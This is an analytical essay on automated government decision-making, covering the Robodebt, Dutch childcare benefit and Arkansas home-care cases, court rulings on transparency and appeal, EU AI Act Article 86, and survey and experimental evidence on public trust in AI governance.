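Australia, the Netherlands and Arkansas have all automated decisions about benefits or care without giving people an adequate way to challenge wrong decisions and have them corrected. All three had courts, elected legislatures and a free press, and their software was crude by today's standards.

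### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a scheme now known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. By law, each payment depended on what the person had actually earned that fortnight. The tax office had income totals for longer periods, so the software spread each total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Anyone who could not explain the difference got a bill. The government took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a judgment in a class action over the scheme.

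Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. For simplicity, say the benefit is $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned. She truthfully reports no income and receives the full $600. The software spreads her $26,000 in wages over all 26 fortnights and calculates that she earned $1,000 in each, which would have entitled her to only $100. It bills her $500 for each fortnight she was on benefits, or $6,500 in total, although she owes nothing.

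The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way, and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), an earlier judgment in the same case, records that the government used private debt collectors as well as its own powers. The 2026 judgment mentions many documented deaths connected with the debts.

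A claimant could have found the fault with a calculator and her old payslips, without understanding AI. The method was opaque because it was kept secret, even from the Cabinet. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2026 judgment quotes the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, which found that the proposal put to the Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The proposal also falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

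People could appeal, and many of those who did won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the government went on using the method for everyone else. The government did not appeal against these rulings, and an appeal might have led to a judgment it could not ignore. When a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero, and the court never ruled on the method in her case.

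The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government kept it going for almost three more years. In 2020 it cancelled the debts and promised refunds. A first settlement, in 2021, added A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and these documents led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million in June 2026. The court expects the last payments in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but it has cost more than A$2.4 billion, according to AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

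### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents could appeal all the way to the highest administrative court, and for years it ruled against them.

The Dutch state made parents responsible for the accuracy of the information behind their childcare benefit. A parent who filled in a form wrongly, or underpaid her share of the costs, could lose the benefit and have to repay all of it. The tax office used a risk model trained on past applications to help choose whom to check. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's indicators included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that officials also treated dual nationality as suspicious, and that parents lost their benefit without being told why.

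Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). That article says social workers removed over 1,600 children from affected families. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), published the same month, says the courts removed 3,104. Neither figure shows how many of those children would have stayed at home if the tax office had not accused their parents.

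A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The national ombudsman had criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017, but the highest administrative court kept endorsing full repayment for small mistakes until October 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the state had breached basic principles of the rule of law, and the government later resigned over its report, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service*. Correction has been slow. By early 2024, 722 families had asked for help over the removal of their children. Thirty of them had been given more visiting rights, and in 23 cases the children had returned home.

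Secrecy did a lot of harm here too, because parents who didn't know what they were accused of could not defend themselves. But publishing the risk model would not have protected a parent from a law that treated her mistake as fraud. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that unsubstantiated risk scores had made things worse, but it mainly blamed parliament, ministers, the agencies and the courts. The committee said that the administrative courts knew how devastating the policy was and failed to protect people from it, and it thought the same thing could happen again.

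### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for helpers who bathe, dress and feed disabled and elderly people at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help they needed. After that, the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm used the answers to put the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. *ARChoices*, a factsheet by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers fought the system, describes how it worked.

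The programme served about 8,800 people, according to the newspaper report *Judge* (Davis, 2018). By May 2016 the algorithm had cut the hours of 47 per cent of those assessed, or roughly 4,000 people by Legal Aid's estimate, and raised the hours of 43 per cent. These figures do not show how large the changes were, but some of the cuts were severe. Davis's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, went from 46 to 35. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017) says that cuts like these left clients without meals and sitting in their own waste.

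The algorithm was a 16-page set of rules that a specialist could work through by hand. It was opaque because it was complex and nobody at the department had learned how it worked. According to Legal Aid's factsheet, the director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they could not explain it and knew of no one in the department who could. The department admitted losing the data it had used to set the hours for each group. Its software and the founder of the classification system got different results when they assessed the same client for a trial.

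Ledgerwood won his appeal in June 2016 because the department's notice had not properly explained the cut. That autumn, a federal judge reached the same conclusion about the notice sent to Jacobs, who died days later, aged 90. But in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016), the judge rejected her claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards. The ruling required the department to send a better notice but allowed it to keep using the algorithm.

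Ledgerwood and six others then sued in a state court. The state's Supreme Court allowed them to sue without first completing the agency's own appeals, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In May 2018, more than two years after the algorithm started setting people's hours, the trial judge barred its use for everyone until the department adopted it properly. He found that the public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*. Within days, the department issued an emergency rule to bring the algorithm back, and he blocked that too.

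The claimants won on a point about public notice, and no court decided whether the algorithm gave people the right amount of care. This kind of protection is fragile, because an agency that explained a bad algorithm clearly and followed the correct steps to adopt it could have kept using it. The department also may not have learned much from losing. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts* reports that Legal Aid later accused it of still sending inadequate notices, this time about a new assessment that had cut a 71-year-old leukaemia patient's help from 33 hours a week to 24.

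### What the courts have required

The strictest rule comes from Germany and is about voting. In the 2005 federal election, about two million people voted on computers that stored their votes only electronically. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this was unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably, without expert knowledge. The court said official tests of sample machines were not enough, since an error or fraud in the software could affect many votes and be hard to notice. It let the election result stand because nobody had shown that the machines had gone wrong, and it did not rule out machines that also produce a paper record.

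This rule should not be applied to every government computer. A claimant can check whether the machine recorded her savings correctly and complain if it didn't, but a voter can't do the same with her vote because ballots are secret. An election also gives a government its authority, so the losers need to be able to see that they lost. For an AI-run government, the rule fits best when citizens vote on whether to keep it. If the imaginary state held such a vote every four years and let the same AI count the ballots in secret, it would fail the German test, however accurate the count was.

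The US Constitution requires due process, which means the state must use fair procedures before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. Houston's school district rated teachers with a secret formula that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test scores, and it could dismiss those with low ratings. In 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their ratings were correct, and even their expert could not reproduce them. The court accepted that the company that owned the formula could keep it secret, but the district could then be required to stop using it to dismiss teachers.

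The district had also told teachers that it could not easily correct a mistake in one score, because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores. A system like that gives an agency a reason to leave errors alone. The case ended in a settlement, so it is a less authoritative precedent than people sometimes suggest. Under the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

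In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government using SyRI, a system that combined data from many agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government would not reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify such a large intrusion. The judges could not assess whether it discriminated against people in poor neighbourhoods. A state may have good reason to hide some indicators from the public, but it can't expect a court to approve a system the court cannot examine.

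In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The European Union's Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The court reasoned that people can't effectively challenge a decision if they don't know how it was made.

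The court said that sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling her how different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation) might be. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Lazar proposes a similar role for an independent party when military secrets are involved.

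### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a right aimed more directly at governments. Under Article 86, as quoted in *EU AI Act*, a person can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Covered systems include those that assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits. The right also applies when an official makes the final decision using the system's output.

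Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but it may not yet be of much use. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed some of its requirements. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, does not include Article 86 in its list of 11 changes. However, the amended *Article 113* delays the rules for this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, including the provision that classifies them as high-risk.

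A ministry could therefore argue that, until then, there are no high-risk systems of this kind for Article 86 to cover. A claimant could reply that the legislators changed other dates but not this one. For now, someone who loses a benefit through a fully automated decision would be wise to also rely on the data protection right in the Austrian case.

### How much agencies disclose

People can't use rights like these if they don't know that a computer decided their case. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that Australian agencies explain on their websites, in plain language, when and how they automate decisions. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner checked the websites of 23 federal agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. It reported in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* that only four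 disclosed, in the information they must publish, that they automated decisions, and those four were unclear about how. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None of the 23 had published a policy on automating decisions.

Some of the other 19 agencies may have had nothing to disclose, since an agency that is allowed to automate decisions may not do so. The OAIC did not ask the agencies whether they did, but it found outside evidence, such as media articles, that two of the 19 were probably automating decisions without disclosing it. It could not tell whether the remaining 17 were, and neither could a member of the public, which is what the review set out to test.

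Under Australian law, an agency that fails to publish a rule or practice must not use it to disadvantage someone who could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had they known about it. This gives agencies a reason to publish their practices, because they may otherwise be unable to enforce them. From 10 December 2026, agencies must also include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to a submission by the Attorney-General's Department. This will help people learn that an automated system exists, though few read privacy policies before applying for a benefit.

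### Whether a government can give reasons without opening the model

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr make the best-known legal case that governments can use machine learning without being able to explain every step. Their 2019 paper, *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, distinguishes two kinds of transparency. "Fishbowl transparency" lets the public see what the government is doing, including its documents and data. "Reasoned transparency" requires the government to justify what it does. They argue that American law requires only limited fishbowl transparency, and that officials can provide reasoned transparency even when they use an inscrutable model.

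Their argument can be set out like this:

1. The law requires a government to give adequate reasons for its decisions, not a complete account of how it reached them.
2. A government gives adequate reasons for using a model if it shows that the model pursues a lawful goal, that its design suits the goal, and that tests confirm it works as intended.
3. Officials can show all of this without knowing why the model weighed the facts in a particular case as it did.
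4. So inscrutability alone does not make it unlawful for a government to rely on machine learning.

Premise 1 fairly describes how American courts treat other technical decisions. When an agency uses a statistical model to set a limit on a pollutant, judges ask whether the agency considered the evidence and reached a reasonable conclusion, and they usually defer to its scientists. In due process cases, judges weigh what the person stands to lose, the cost to the government, and the risk of a mistake, including how far extra safeguards would reduce it. A model that makes fewer mistakes than officials would do well on the last factor.

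This standard is harder to meet than it may sound, and the governments in the three scandals would have struggled to meet it. Under Robodebt, the government pursued debts that had no legal basis. Arkansas had lost the data behind its home-care hours and could not explain how its software was supposed to work. Houston could not have shown teachers that their scores were right. None of these failures happened because machine learning is inscrutable, which supports Coglianese and Lehr's view that the term "black box" can distract people from simpler questions.

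The main objection is that premise 2 justifies using the model in general but may not justify what it did to one person. Suppose the housing ministry writes to a claimant, "Parliament authorised this model, it is right 97 per cent of the time, and here are the savings and income figures it used." She can point out a wrong figure, but if the figures are right and the model has still refused her, she can't tell whether she is one of the 3 per cent or what she would have to prove. The average may also hide a group, such as the women in refuges, for whom the model hardly works.

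Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron object on different grounds in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). They argue that legislatures give agencies power largely because agencies are supposed to have expertise, so an agency that can't explain its own system loses that justification. I think this is right about Arkansas but less convincing about an agency whose staff chose a model carefully, tested it against alternatives and know where it fails. That takes expertise too, even if nobody can follow the model's calculations.

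Judges who are used to deferring to an agency's scientists might also accept a supplier's accuracy figures without asking who produced them or which claims they left out. Coglianese and Lehr's standard protects people only if courts insist on seeing the tests. Claimants can also win over the wording of a letter without overturning the method, as happened in federal court in Arkansas.

Justifying the use of a model does not fully justify each decision it makes, but an appeal can supply much of what is missing. If a claimant challenges a refusal, a reviewer can set aside the model's answer, check the claimant's bank statements and apply the published rules herself. She does not need to know why the model refused, and she can give reasons for her own decision that another person can dispute.

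Review works much less well when there is no rule to apply. If the AI denies a family early help because it predicts a low risk of eviction, a reviewer can't look up the right answer. She can check the facts and make her own estimate, but it may be worse than the AI's. The state could reduce the harm by using such predictions only to offer extra help, never to take away something people are entitled to. A claimant who objects to a policy, such as a rent ceiling she thinks the AI set too low, needs a parliament that can change it, because a reviewer who ignored the ceiling in her case would be making policy for one person.

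### What a workable appeal needs

For individual decisions, the failures and rulings suggest five requirements:

- **Notice.** The claimant should get a letter before the payment stops, saying in plain language what the AI decided, that an AI decided it, and how to appeal. Her payments should continue in the meantime. American Medicaid, the health programme that funded the care in Arkansas, generally requires this if people appeal in time. But Arkansas Medicaid's *Section 160.000 Administrative Reconsideration and Appeals* includes an exception for disputes that turn out to be only about law or policy. A faulty algorithm written into policy might fall under that exception, so people could lose their care just when the fault affects everyone. Legal Aid's factsheet also warns that those who lose an appeal owe the cost of the care they received while waiting, which could frighten people with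 good cases out of appealing.

- **Reasons.** The letter should list the facts the AI used and the rule that led to the refusal, so that the claimant knows what to dispute. "Your savings are 9,400 and the limit is 8,000" is enough for a woman to reply that half the money belongs to her sister. "Our model assessed your circumstances" is not. If the ministry can't give a reason specific to her, it should pay her or have a person decide the claim afresh.

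- **A reviewer who can overturn the decision.** The reviewer should be independent of the ministry, see the whole file and be free to depart from the AI's answer. She should not consult the same model, which would probably repeat its mistake. The Dutch case shows that independence isn't sufficient, because judges can be independent and still apply a cruel rule for years. Reviewers therefore also need the power to refuse a grossly disproportionate result and to send a bad rule back to parliament.

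- **A deadline with consequences.** Someone about to lose her home can't wait two years. Suppose 20,000 claimants appeal each year and each case takes three hours. That is 60,000 hours of work, or about 36 full-time reviewers, which is affordable for a state that handles 1,000,000 claims. If the ministry has not answered within, say, 30 days, the claimant should win by default until it does. Otherwise the ministry saves money by hiring too few reviewers.

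- **Correction for everyone affected by the same fault.** Suppose the AI wrongly counts the whole of a joint account as the claimant's savings, and this affects 20,000 people. If one in 20 appeals and all of them win, 1,000 people get their money and 19,000 don't. After the first few successful appeals, the ministry should have to search its records for the same mistake, then either correct every case or ask a higher court to rule on the method. It should also publish the rulings, so that claimants and their lawyers can see the pattern. Tshilidzi Marwala worries that machines make mistakes faster than appeals can correct them, but a ministry that has kept proper records can use the corrected system to re-decide all 20,000 claims in days. Australia's tribunal had found the fault in Robodebt years before the scheme ended, and no one made the government apply its rulings to the other debts.

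## What surveys and experiments show about public trust

An AI-run government could make accurate decisions and correct its errors quickly but still fail because people refuse to accept it. Surveys can estimate how many people would accept AI rule, and experiments can show what changes their minds. Neither can show whether people should accept it, since people can trust a system that doesn't deserve their trust.

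### What the pollsters asked

Two often-quoted polls come from the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain. *European Tech Insights 2019* reports that 25 per cent of the 2,576 adults surveyed in eight European countries in January 2019 were somewhat or totally in favour of "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". *European Tech Insights 2021* reports that 51 per cent of Europeans supported having fewer members of parliament and giving the spare seats to an algorithm. The second poll covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, including China and the United States, according to NBC Washington.

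The questions in the two polls differed, so the results don't show that support for AI rule doubled in two years. The second question described an algorithm that would use people's data "to maximise your interests", which assumes that it works and acts in their interest. It also gave the algorithm only some of the seats. Support also changed very differently across the countries in both polls. It rose from 26 to 66 per cent in Spain, but stayed at 31 per cent in Britain and went from 43 to 44 per cent in the Netherlands. With roughly 300 people per country, any of these figures could easily be off by five points, but that can't explain the 40-point rise in Spain.

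Newer figures come from the Collective Intelligence Project, which wants the public to have more say over AI. It runs online discussions called Global Dialogues, each with about 1,000 people from around 70 countries. Its best-known result, in the *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, is that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in the fourth round, 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. Some people may trust both, so the share who trust the chatbot but not the officials could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if everyone who trusts officials also trusts the chatbot, to 58 per cent, if nobody trusts both.

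The project's own review of the year, *Democracy and AI* (2025), reports the same 58 per cent for a different question, whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than local elected representatives. The review is probably wrong, because *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, which combines three of the project's rounds from 2025, puts agreement that AI could make better decisions than government representatives at 38 per cent. Tech and Social Cohesion also gives 38 per cent.

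The ninth round, covered in CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (August 2026), had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. Its questions were more directly about power, and the answers were much less favourable to AI.

| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | Should AI make important decisions about running the country? | 25% in favour |
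| IE University, 2021 | Should an algorithm take some seats in parliament? | 51% of Europeans in favour |
| IE University, 2021 | Should an AI or a human decide on your welfare payments? | 30% of Europeans chose AI |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Could AI make better decisions for you than your government representatives? | 38% agreed |
| Global Dialogues, ninth round | Could AI make better decisions for you than elected representatives? | 36.6% agreed |
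| Global Dialogues, ninth round | How would you most like community decisions handled? | 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them |
| Global Dialogues, ninth round | Should AI decide the rules everyone lives under, if it is more accurate than humans? | 65.8% said never |

In the same round, ten times as many people thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives as wanted AI to make community decisions for them. The first question compared AI with politicians, while the second also let people choose to decide for themselves. Of those asked, 49.7 per cent wanted to do that with an AI helping them understand the issues. Only 8.4 per cent wanted another human to decide for them, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. The second question may understate how much delegation people would accept in practice, because it asked about community decisions, and a country can't ask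 everyone to vote on every housing claim.

Journalists can easily confuse support for AI assistance with support for AI control. The project found that 47.8 per cent of people preferred AI assistance with decisions about spending local taxes, while 28 per cent preferred human assistance. CleanTechnica took a similar result to mean that people would let an AI set tax policy and grant liquor licences.

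The participants are not typical of the world's population either. The project recruits them online, and 67 per cent in the ninth round were under 35. In 2021, younger Europeans were keener than older ones on the algorithm in parliament, so a more typical sample might have been even less willing to hand over decisions. A much larger survey, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that over half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Global Dialogues, because people can like their own chatbot and still be wary of AI in general.

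*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent of people approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. It also reports that AI candidates in several countries attracted more media attention than votes. In Tama, a city of 150,000 people near Tokyo, support for an "AI mayor" fell in later elections, to only 516 votes in 2022. Voters may have disliked the campaign or the people behind it rather than the idea.

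### AI alone, AI with politicians, and AI that nobody can follow

Experiments can test one feature of AI rule at a time. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, asked 572 people to judge three ways of setting the European Union's annual budget: politicians deciding alone, an AI deciding alone, or politicians choosing among the AI's suggestions. Participants rated each arrangement on how democratic it was, how good the process was and how good the resulting policies would be.

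Starke and Lünich divided 572 people among three arrangements for making political decisions: politicians alone, politicians with AI, and AI alone. Participants thought politicians deciding alone was the most democratic. The study found no difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI in how people rated the process and results, although the groups may have been too small to reveal a small difference. Participants tended to see AI deciding alone as illegitimate. Starke and Lünich warn that voters might reject even a fair and transparent system that produced good policies.

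People responded well to the mixed arrangement when it was described as one in which politicians made the decisions. A government could describe its system the same way even if its officials approved whatever the AI suggested. The experiment can't show whether people would still accept the arrangement once they learned that officials were doing this.

A British experiment tested opacity more directly. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), by Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, analysed the answers of 1,198 people who had each read three short descriptions of public services, one each on tax, welfare and bail. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work, while others had an AI doing it and explained the benefits. The rest also described the AI and its benefits, but added a paragraph about one of three drawbacks. Either the government would come to depend on the AI, people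 could not properly challenge its decisions, or the AI was opaque.

Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also strengthened people's feeling that they were losing control over government decisions, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). When the description mentioned opacity, that feeling rose from 4.14 to 5.43 on a scale from 1 to 7, a large effect of 0.88 standard deviations, and trust in government fell below its level when human officials made the decisions. The other two drawbacks had similar effects. After reading about any one of the three, between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of people wanted the state to use less AI.

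This is good evidence that opacity worries people when someone points it out. But the paragraph on opacity also raised concerns about data privacy, which may explain part of the effect, and no participants read a paragraph about how hard it is to know why a human official refused a claim. Zerilli and his co-authors think people judge AI more harshly because they overestimate how open officials are. To test this, researchers would need to describe the opacity of both AI and officials and see whether the difference in trust shrinks.

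Wuttke and colleagues predict "failure by success", in which a government introduces AI, people enjoy the faster service, the government expands its use of AI, and trust falls as people learn more about the drawbacks. That is plausible, but the experiment measured reactions minutes after people read a description. Someone who has received the right housing payment from an opaque AI every month for five years might stop caring about opacity, or might care a great deal after one wrong refusal.

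### When the decision goes your way

People's views of a procedure also depend on what it decides. *For Me or Against Me?* reports experiments in which an AI or a human made a decision that was favourable or unfavourable to the participant. The outcome affected how fair the AI seemed compared with the human. It also reports a second study, with 421 Americans, that examined whether this effect extended to accepting the decision.

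Liu and Moore found a similar pattern for moral questions in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*. Whether an AI's verdict fitted people's existing beliefs influenced how much they trusted the AI and how fair they thought its procedure was. Outsiders can't see the procedure in an opaque system, so they may be judging it fair because they liked the answer.

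This makes satisfaction surveys hard to interpret. Suppose the AI in the imaginary state approves 80 per cent of housing claims, and 90 per cent of successful claimants call it fair, compared with 30 per cent of those it refuses. Overall, 78 per cent of claimants will call it fair. Now suppose it starts approving 95 per cent of claims, including many from people who don't qualify. If the two groups answer as before, the overall figure will rise to 87 per cent, and the ministry could report that public confidence had grown even though the system had got worse.

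*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an experiment in which 181 people encountered policy decisions that went against their stated preferences. An AI interviewer had collected people's personal experiences of the issues, and an interactive display showed these alongside predicted support for each policy. Using the display increased participants' trust and made these decisions seem more legitimate to them.

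The result is encouraging for using language models in public consultations. It is much weaker evidence for AI rule, because the display helped people understand one another, and they were not asked to accept a decision merely because a machine had made it.

### Faith in machines or distrust of politicians

One explanation for why people might want an AI to govern is that they have a kind of faith in machines, perhaps like a believer's faith in an oracle. The best-known evidence for a link with religion comes from *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023). In its eight experiments, with 2,462 people in total, thinking about God made people more willing to consider an AI's recommendations on matters such as food, mutual funds and dental procedures.

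Their explanation was that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers. They also tested whether people accepted AI because it seems mysterious, as God does, but did not find evidence for this. So even the original study gives little support to the argument that people will accept an inscrutable AI as they accept an inscrutable God.

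The main effect may not be real either. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* and found no statistically significant effect on reliance on AI. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four experiments. A correlation of 0.03 would account for less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

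In *Reply to Moore et al* (2024), Karataş and Cutright argued that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions and on their existing attitudes to AI. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, so they have not refuted everything in the original paper. The original paper also included data from 21 countries on the use of automated financial advisers, but these can't show that thinking about God caused anyone to use one. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* gives a further reason for caution. It reports that two replications with 1,104 people failed to confirm an earlier finding that reminders of God make people take more risks.

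The claim that religious belief prepares people for AI rule is not yet reliable. All of these experiments also tested advice that people could ignore, which is very different from a government decision.

The other explanation, which the researchers at IE University suggested in 2019 but did not test, is that people are tired of politicians. In the 2021 poll, 51 per cent of Europeans would give AI seats in parliament, but only 30 per cent would let it decide their welfare payments, even though the pollsters told them that AI is often more accurate than humans. Faith in machines alone would not explain this gap, because people with such faith should prefer AI whoever it replaced. In the Global Dialogues, people trusted family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 56.6 per cent trusted AI chatbots but only 34.6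 per cent trusted AI companies.

That pattern fits distrust of politicians better than faith in machines, but distrust can't be the only cause. Only 17 per cent of Americans trust their government to do what is right, according to a Pew Research Center figure quoted by CleanTechnica, while about 40 per cent of people across the OECD's mostly rich member countries report high trust in theirs. If distrust alone produced support for AI rule, Americans should have been among the strongest supporters, but in the 2021 poll 60 per cent of them opposed giving an algorithm seats in parliament. This is only a rough check, because the trust figures come from different surveys with different questions.

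Jeff Sebo, who directs a centre on minds and ethics at New York University, offers a simpler explanation. Chatbots are always available, focus on one person and answer every question patiently, while politicians often seem distant. He adds that a chatbot can seem neutral even when it is taking a side. He may well be right, but people see that patience only in conversation, and a system that refuses a housing claim might never talk to the claimant.

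A pollster could separate these explanations by randomly varying the alternative to AI. Suppose the pollster asks 3,000 people who should set housing policy. A third choose between an AI and a minister, a third between an AI and a panel of judges, and a third between an AI and an assembly of ordinary citizens. If the AI gets 50 per cent against the minister but 20 per cent against the citizens, much of its support is opposition to the minister, and a government could respond by creating the assembly. If it gets about 50 per cent in all three groups, people probably support the AI for its own qualities.

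### Explanations that reassure

A government can make its use of AI more transparent by giving people access to the algorithm or by explaining the algorithm's decisions. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) compared the two. Participants read about either a refused visa application, where the rules leave little room for judgement, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where there is more room. Access to the algorithm was not enough to maintain trust. Explaining the decision mattered more, although the effects varied between the two cases.

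FORRT records one replication, by Fang and colleagues (2025), with a mixed outcome. Their study in China confirmed that explanations raise trust but found that access raises it too. By contrast, *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* reports that explainability did not appear to influence trust among 1,921 people from 20 countries. People who understood statistics better were less inclined to trust algorithms with high-stakes decisions, perhaps because they were more aware of the risks.

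This result is awkward for a government that wants to be both trusted and trustworthy. Independent experts need access to the model to find hidden faults, but that access may do little to reassure the public. A letter of explanation may reassure claimants much more, but it gives experts very little information.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* describes two experiments, the second with 1,005 people, on algorithms that make recommendations to users of digital police services. Giving any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, regardless of what the explanation contains.

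If receiving a letter of explanation is enough to make people trust the system more, then an inaccurate or incomplete letter will also raise trust, even if it hides the real reason for the decision. In the British experiment, describing AI's benefits raised trust in government, while mentioning its opacity lowered it. A ministry that cared only about its poll ratings would therefore have an incentive to send more letters and disclose less about what it doesn't understand.

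Explanations can also lower trust in a faulty system, as they did for the image classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves. So researchers shouldn't count an explanation as successful just because trust goes up. They could show people a sound system and a faulty one, with and without explanations. If explanations raise trust in both from 50 to 70 per cent, they are persuading people without helping them tell the two apart. They do help if trust rises to 70 per cent for the sound system and falls to 30 per cent for the faulty one.

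The housing ministry could run a similar test on its refusal letters. It could send each claimant one of two versions at random, have officials re-check a sample of refusals from each group, and compare how many wrongly refused claimants in each group appealed. Suppose claimants rate the new letter as clearer and more trustworthy, but only 20 per cent of those wrongly refused appeal after receiving it, compared with 40 per cent after the old one. The ministry should then go back to the old letter, because the new one leads more people to give up money they are owed.
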